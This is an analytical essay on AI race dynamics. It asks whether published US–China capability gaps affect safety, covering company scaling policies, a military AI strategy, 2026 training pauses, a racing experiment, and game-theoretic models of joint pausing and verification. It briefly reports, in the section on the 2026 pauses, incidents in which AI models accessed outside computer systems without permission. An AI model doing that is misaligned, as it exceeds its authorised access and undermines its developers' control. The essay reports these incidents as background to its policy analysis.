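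Published estimates of AI gaps could also enter Anthropic's regular risk reports. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' when industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models would be dangerous anyway. An independent estimate of the gap might be useful evidence for that comparison. If the argument about other developers plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

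The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is in the lead. This is roughly true of its promises to delay, except for its promise to match careful rivals. But Anthropic kept some commitments that don't depend on what others do, such as maintaining at least its current protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

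Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still prefer the change to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. The old rules also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting this could have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

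Anthropic's change is unusually clear evidence of a developer lowering its promised level of safety because of competition. The company kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones, so the change isn't evidence that it tested less. For example, Anthropic had planned to require itself to have security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, but now only recommends it. In explaining the change, Anthropic mentioned other developers in general but no measured gap.

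Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It argued that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own use of them may depend on whether other organizations do the same. Because this condition depends on other organizations' precautions rather than their capabilities, a published capability gap would have no obvious effect on Google DeepMind's decision.

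### A military that is ahead and in a hurry

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote the sentence that Arbel and Tokson quote, in which he ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. He didn't define imperfect alignment, which could cover anything from a chatbot that misreads a request to a weapon that attacks the wrong target. His orders give a better idea of what he wanted:

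- The military must be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and this will be a primary criterion when it buys them.
- A Barrier Removal Board will meet monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't written into law.
- Officials must treat trade-offs involving risk as if the country were at war.

Hegseth asserted that the American military was ahead of its adversaries, but he cited no measured gap and did not name China. His department promised to extend that lead when it announced the strategy in *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy*. Hegseth meant a lead in the military use of AI, which the published comparisons of models don't measure. The strategy also has a classified annex, so he may have had secret estimates. His public statement counts against the idea that a state will be more careful if it believes it is ahead.

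A wide capability gap would in principle give the military more time for testing. If American models are eight months ahead when they come out, the military could test one for three months and still have five months before any Chinese developer matched it. Hegseth's deadline allows one month whatever the gap is. He might reply that China could put its own models into service faster, which would erase the American lead in practice. The Cipher Brief's argument that armed forces need years to put new AI to use supports his emphasis on adoption, but it also implies that two more months of testing would make little difference.

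Inkstick objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, but he wanted the monthly progress reports to focus on how quickly projects deploy it. The government announced in advance that it would accept less safety in exchange for speed, and it did not need a published measurement of a gap to justify this. This evidence does not show that the military has since skipped a particular test.

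### Using a lead to slow down

Hegseth wanted to extend a lead, but the leader can also use a lead to make time for safety work. A developer that is four months ahead can spend two more months on testing and still be first. Dario Amodei argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Pacing means deliberately holding AI development to a speed that safety work can match.

People who oppose slowing down reply that a narrow gap leaves no time for it. Trump gave a version of this answer in September when he refused to slow development. If China is four months behind and keeps improving at the same speed, a four-month pause would erase the lead.

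The national gap matters more if American companies slow down together. Suppose OpenAI is one month ahead of Anthropic and four months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If OpenAI alone stops for two months, it falls a month behind Anthropic, so it has a reason not to stop even though no Chinese company would catch it. If both stop for two months, OpenAI keeps its lead over Anthropic and is still two months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If American companies agreed to pause together, the national gap would therefore be the main limit on how long they could do so. Published estimates of that gap would then matter more than they do while the companies are racing each other, because a lead of eight months would allow a much longer joint pause than a lead of four.

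This calculation may exaggerate how much of their lead American companies would lose by pausing. Some Chinese progress depends on learning from American models, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests. If American companies released nothing new for two months, Chinese developers would have less to copy and might gain less than two months on them. The loss would still be close to two months if Chinese developers could find the next advance themselves, or if they still had a lot to learn from models already public.

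### The pauses of 2026

Events between July and September 2026 offer a rough test of the claim that a narrow gap leaves no time to slow down. The American lead seemed small once Kimi K3 appeared in July. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their training after safety incidents in which AI models accessed outside computer systems without permission.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

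These decisions show that a company can slow down even when the national gap looks small. They are much weaker evidence about whether a narrow gap discourages caution, because the incidents also changed the companies' incentives. A company that has just had an accident has more reason to expect that carrying on will cause harm, damage its reputation or lead to new laws. OpenAI might have paused for much longer if everyone had thought China was two years behind. A fair comparison would need a similar incident when the gap seemed wide.

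The September pause was also fairly short. Eleven days is about 9% of a four-month lead and less than 5% of an eight-month one, so a company willing to give up that much might still refuse a three-month delay for tests. Holding back a finished model can cost more in lost sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow a company's research, because the company may be able to keep using the model internally.

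OpenAI wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure models must stay ahead of what they can do, which measures its safety work against its own models and not a rival's. A company that strictly followed this principle would behave the same way whatever the published gap. OpenAI's own account can't establish that the company follows it strictly, since a company has little reason to disclose that worry about a competitor shortened a pause.

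### Learning whether rivals are careful

A company that wants others to slow down with it needs to know whether they have. Published gaps are poor evidence of this, because a rival that has paused and a rival that has tried and failed to improve can have the same score. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies, one of Amodei's proposals, could learn much more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and the alignment of its models.

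Publishing these evaluators' findings could affect safety differently from publishing measurements of a gap. Evidence that OpenAI is careful would help meet Anthropic's condition for matching its rivals, while evidence that a developer with a dangerous model is careless could help meet OpenAI's condition for weakening its own safeguards. But Anthropic's condition requires evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, and assessments at American companies would provide none about a Chinese competitor.

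Outsiders would probably need the Chinese government's consent to examine Chinese developers in the same way. The United States and China could negotiate such access in the AI dialogue they agreed to in September 2026. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to inspections or a common pace, and the agreement alone gave American companies little reason to expect that Chinese developers would pause when they did.

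## A race experiment and models of mutual slowing, 2026

A company that would slow down if its rivals did needs to know what they are doing. An experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how people in a race react to a rival's precautions as well as to its position. In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when competitors who fear a shared disaster would slow down together. Both papers suggest that seeing a rival's conduct matters at least as much as knowing how far ahead it is.

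### A race game with safe and unsafe moves

Each player took the role of a company racing one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid each player 1 unit if both chose the safe move and 2 units if both chose the unsafe move. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6.

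Unsafe moves raised a winner's risk of a "setback", in which the winner lost everything they had earned in the race. Losers did not face this risk. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who made unsafe moves a third of the time faced a 20% risk.

These rules made a little unsafe play very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length under the rules, and the rival always moves safely. A player who also always moves safely will tie and earn 59 units. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units. Even in the 90% group, that player has only a 10% risk of losing the earnings, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. As in the 2013 model, even the smallest lead wins the whole prize, so luck does not weaken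 the temptation.

### What the players did

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's taste for risk in a separate gambling task to predict unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. Players in both groups chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time.

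The researchers added the 10% group later, and 64% of its players' moves were unsafe. People may therefore respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. But more than two thirds of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group, so something other than risk might explain why the groups played differently.

The better-known findings come from an analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, which the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players tended to move unsafely after their rival had done so, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player whose own last move was safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival's last move had been unsafe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

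The preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs of players being generally less safe than others, gave a weaker result. Its coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.282 (p = 0.057), so some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only in an analysis that adjusted for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the effect was smaller and could easily have been chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just moved unsafely, those ahead were slightly more likely to do it again. One likely reason is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders included many of the people most willing to make them.

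Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players follow simple rules and the more successful rules spread. At a maximum risk of 10%, the most successful rule was to always move unsafely. At 60%, it was to start with an unsafe move and then copy the rival, and at 90%, it was to start with a safe move and then copy the rival. The model best matched the choices of the experiment's participants when it included a lot of random behavior, so its explanation of those choices is plausible but not strongly supported.

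Every player could see both competitors' positions, past moves and accumulated risk, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding the standings would have made anyone safer. Its firmest result also concerns a rival's most recent move, which a published capability gap doesn't show.

Another limit is that the risk fell only on the player who chose it. A reckless rival could cost a careful player the prize and some of the pay in each round, but could not cause that player a setback. One AI company's disaster might also harm other companies, and the experiment can't show whether that shared risk would make people more careful or less. Someone playing for £2 may also behave quite differently from someone running an AI company.

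### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a danger to both competitors. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. It keeps earning money from what it has built, although a rival that continues will take some of its profits. The risk of disaster comes from developing the most advanced technology and ends only when both firms have stopped.

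Suppose another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% but has a 2% chance of destroying them. A firm that cares only about profit will continue. If the month would instead raise profits by 2% and had a 3% chance of destroying them, the firm would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. In the model, the risk eventually outweighs the gain as the technology advances.

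If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will take the technology past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The technology will still get at least as far as a monopolist would have taken it.

Stronger competition can raise the level of technology at which firms stop development. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market. If they always split it equally, they stop at a level of about 1. If a better product wins a larger share, the limit can rise to about 3.5, where further development is nearly three times as risky.

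A delay in noticing that a rival has stopped makes stopping less attractive, because the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until there is a disaster. With a short delay, the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second and gain a little extra profit. The technology then goes somewhat past the limit, by an average amount roughly proportional to the delay.

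### When faster detection makes things worse

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish three levels of trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational and would stop under the right conditions:

- At low trust, both firms race until a disaster happens.
- At intermediate trust, they might both stop immediately or both race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do.
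- At high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the highest possible probability of this falls to a quarter each time the odds of trust double.

Whether a given level of trust counts as high or low depends on how quickly firms can detect that a rival has stopped. The table below uses the numbers from the paper's example and treats its unit of time as a year. Each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. The entries are a firm's expected profits, in years of current profit. The first two options assume that a rational rival stops on an agreed date, and the last two assume that it keeps going until it sees the other firm stop.

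| Average delay in detecting a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

When detection takes three years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm does better to stop on the agreed date. When it takes one year, waiting is better, so both firms wait and the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still worse than racing, because the rival would take too long to follow. When detection takes three months, stopping first becomes better than racing, and a rational rival soon follows. With these numbers, early stopping is impossible if the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years.

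In this extreme example, a successful joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, which is why firms consider stopping for a rival they trust so little. But the basic problem seems realistic, since with better monitoring a firm loses less by waiting for a rival to stop first.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark concluded from the paper that a slowdown would require tools for checking what companies say and do, and would require companies to share information about their AI development. He compared this to nuclear arms control. His conclusion is reasonable, but a modest improvement in checking could break up an agreement that a larger improvement would support. The word "transparency" can also mislead, because Fudenberg and Koh's July draft used it to mean how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, which publishing test scores might not affect at all.

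### Keeping pace with safety research

AI companies can restart after a pause, as OpenAI did after 11 days in September. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore model firms that can choose any speed and change it at any time. They also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle safely. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms could advance. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Two firms are "pacing" when they both stay exactly on it.

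Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%. If both race, both firms' profits grow by about 4% a year. If safety research moves at half their top speed and both keep pace with it, profits grow by about 2%. What the firms do then depends on the yearly risk of disaster above the threshold, which this example treats as constant:

- If the risk is below 2%, joint pacing can't last, because the extra growth from racing is worth more to each firm than the risk costs it.
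- If the risk is between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both possible. Both firms prefer pacing if the risk is above 2%, but neither can bring it about alone.
- If the risk is above 5%, pacing is still possible but constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

These firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety research would help too. If it moved at 80% of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 2%, because the firms would give up less growth to keep pace with it.

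When pacing works and one firm is ahead, the firm behind develops at full speed until it catches up. A leader above the threshold may go a little further and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. A leader that is already on the threshold keeps pace with safety research while its rival closes the gap. But if the leader is too far above the threshold, it races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and expose it to too much risk.

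A careful leader may therefore give up its lead on purpose. If the leader advances at half speed while it does safety research, a rival that is three months of full-speed work behind catches up after six months. A published gap would then shrink to zero because the leader slowed down, even though the rival had not sped up.

Whether the leader slows down also depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up. In another of the paper's examples, if the rival will keep racing anyway, the leader earns slightly less by letting it catch up than by racing immediately. But if the leader expects both firms to pace once the rival has caught up, it prefers to slow down. The gap is the same in both cases, so the leader could not decide from its size alone.

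### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh account for unreleased models by assuming a fixed lag before a firm can see a rival's new capability. During the lag, a firm can break an agreement to slow down without anyone noticing. If the agreed pace is half speed and the lag is six months, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. A longer lag increases the gain from breaking the agreement, which makes the agreed pace harder to sustain.

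In the example above, suppose that firms also discount future profits by 5% a year. If the yearly risk is 2.5%, pacing can survive a lag of up to about five and a half years. If the risk is 2.1%, barely above the level at which pacing becomes possible, the limit is about 13 months. Both limits are much longer than a few months of testing before release. But if AI progress accelerated and every rate in the example were ten times as high, the limits would fall to about seven months and six weeks, respectively, and hidden models would be a much more serious obstacle.

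The lag matters only when the risk is in a middle range. When the risk is low, firms won't pace no matter how much they can see, and when it is high enough, they can pace no matter how long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster information never makes pacing harder, because neither firm fears that the other is irrational.

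### Measuring capability and monitoring conduct

A published gap measures how capable competitors' models are, but competitors who want to slow down together need evidence of whether each has slowed or stopped. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer agree to pause on 1 January, but one secretly continues training. The published gap won't change until that developer releases a new model, perhaps in July, when it has had six months to get ahead. An honest developer that releases a model in February might appear to have cheated, even if it finished the model in December.

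Capability can reveal something about conduct, though. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm discovers cheating by noticing that its rival's capability has risen too fast. Frequent and precise tests of internal models could reveal cheating this way in practice, but published estimates of national gaps are too imprecise. A developer that secretly raced for three months at twice the agreed speed would gain a month and a half, while the main estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from about four to eight months.

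A published gap could still help negotiators work out how quickly they need to detect cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the lag between two countries from the catch-up time, which is how long the laggard would need to reach a leader that had stopped. In the paper's example, a laggard six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If the laggard had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

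The catch-up time also shrinks during a pause, because countries keep adding chips. After two years it has fallen from twelve months to less than six, although the capability gap has not changed. Cheating then becomes harder to respond to in time, and a voluntary agreement in Gan's example stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Negotiators would therefore need to know how much computing power each side has as well as the published gap, though the exact figures depend on assumptions about a future scenario.

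Knowing the gap could also help a government decide whether to seek an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose whether to race toward artificial superintelligence or pause. Its main inputs are the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and how uncertain the technology is. Even a perfect measurement of the gap would supply only one of these inputs, and it would not show whether the other country later kept to an agreement.

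More direct monitoring would focus on data centers. The think tank IFP has proposed that CAISI and the AI industry jointly develop verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also wants American intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation. These methods could reveal a large training run long before anyone could test the resulting model. But IFP also recommends tighter export controls to extend the American lead, and Chinese officials might be reluctant to accept inspections from a country openly trying to keep theirs behind.

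### What monitoring reveals about the gap

Inspections that show whether a rival has slowed down can also show how close it is. An inspector who examines a developer's chips and training records will learn something about how capable its next model is likely to be. Suppose two countries each believe they are six months ahead, and inspections reveal that they are level. If their agreement then collapses, they resume racing with knowledge of each other's position, which is the most dangerous state of knowledge in the 2013 model.

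Arms control has a similar problem. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

Fudenberg and Koh's papers don't account for this harm either. In *Racing to Ruin*, the two firms are always level while both are still developing, and they know it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms know each other's starting capabilities. Monitoring in these models can't reveal an unexpectedly close rival, so we can't use them to judge whether its benefits would outweigh the harm of doing so.

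Inspectors could reduce the problem by keeping a developer's test scores confidential and reporting only whether it had complied with the agreement. This would work best for a complete pause, because any large training run would be a violation and nobody would need to test the model. It would be harder for pacing, since inspectors would have to measure how fast capability was rising.

An inspector's report of cheating could also make rivals less careful, since the players in the experiment tended to move unsafely after their rival did. But hiding violations would not solve this. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when risk is in the middle range, firms with hidden models keep to the agreed pace because they expect that a rival that caught them cheating would start racing.
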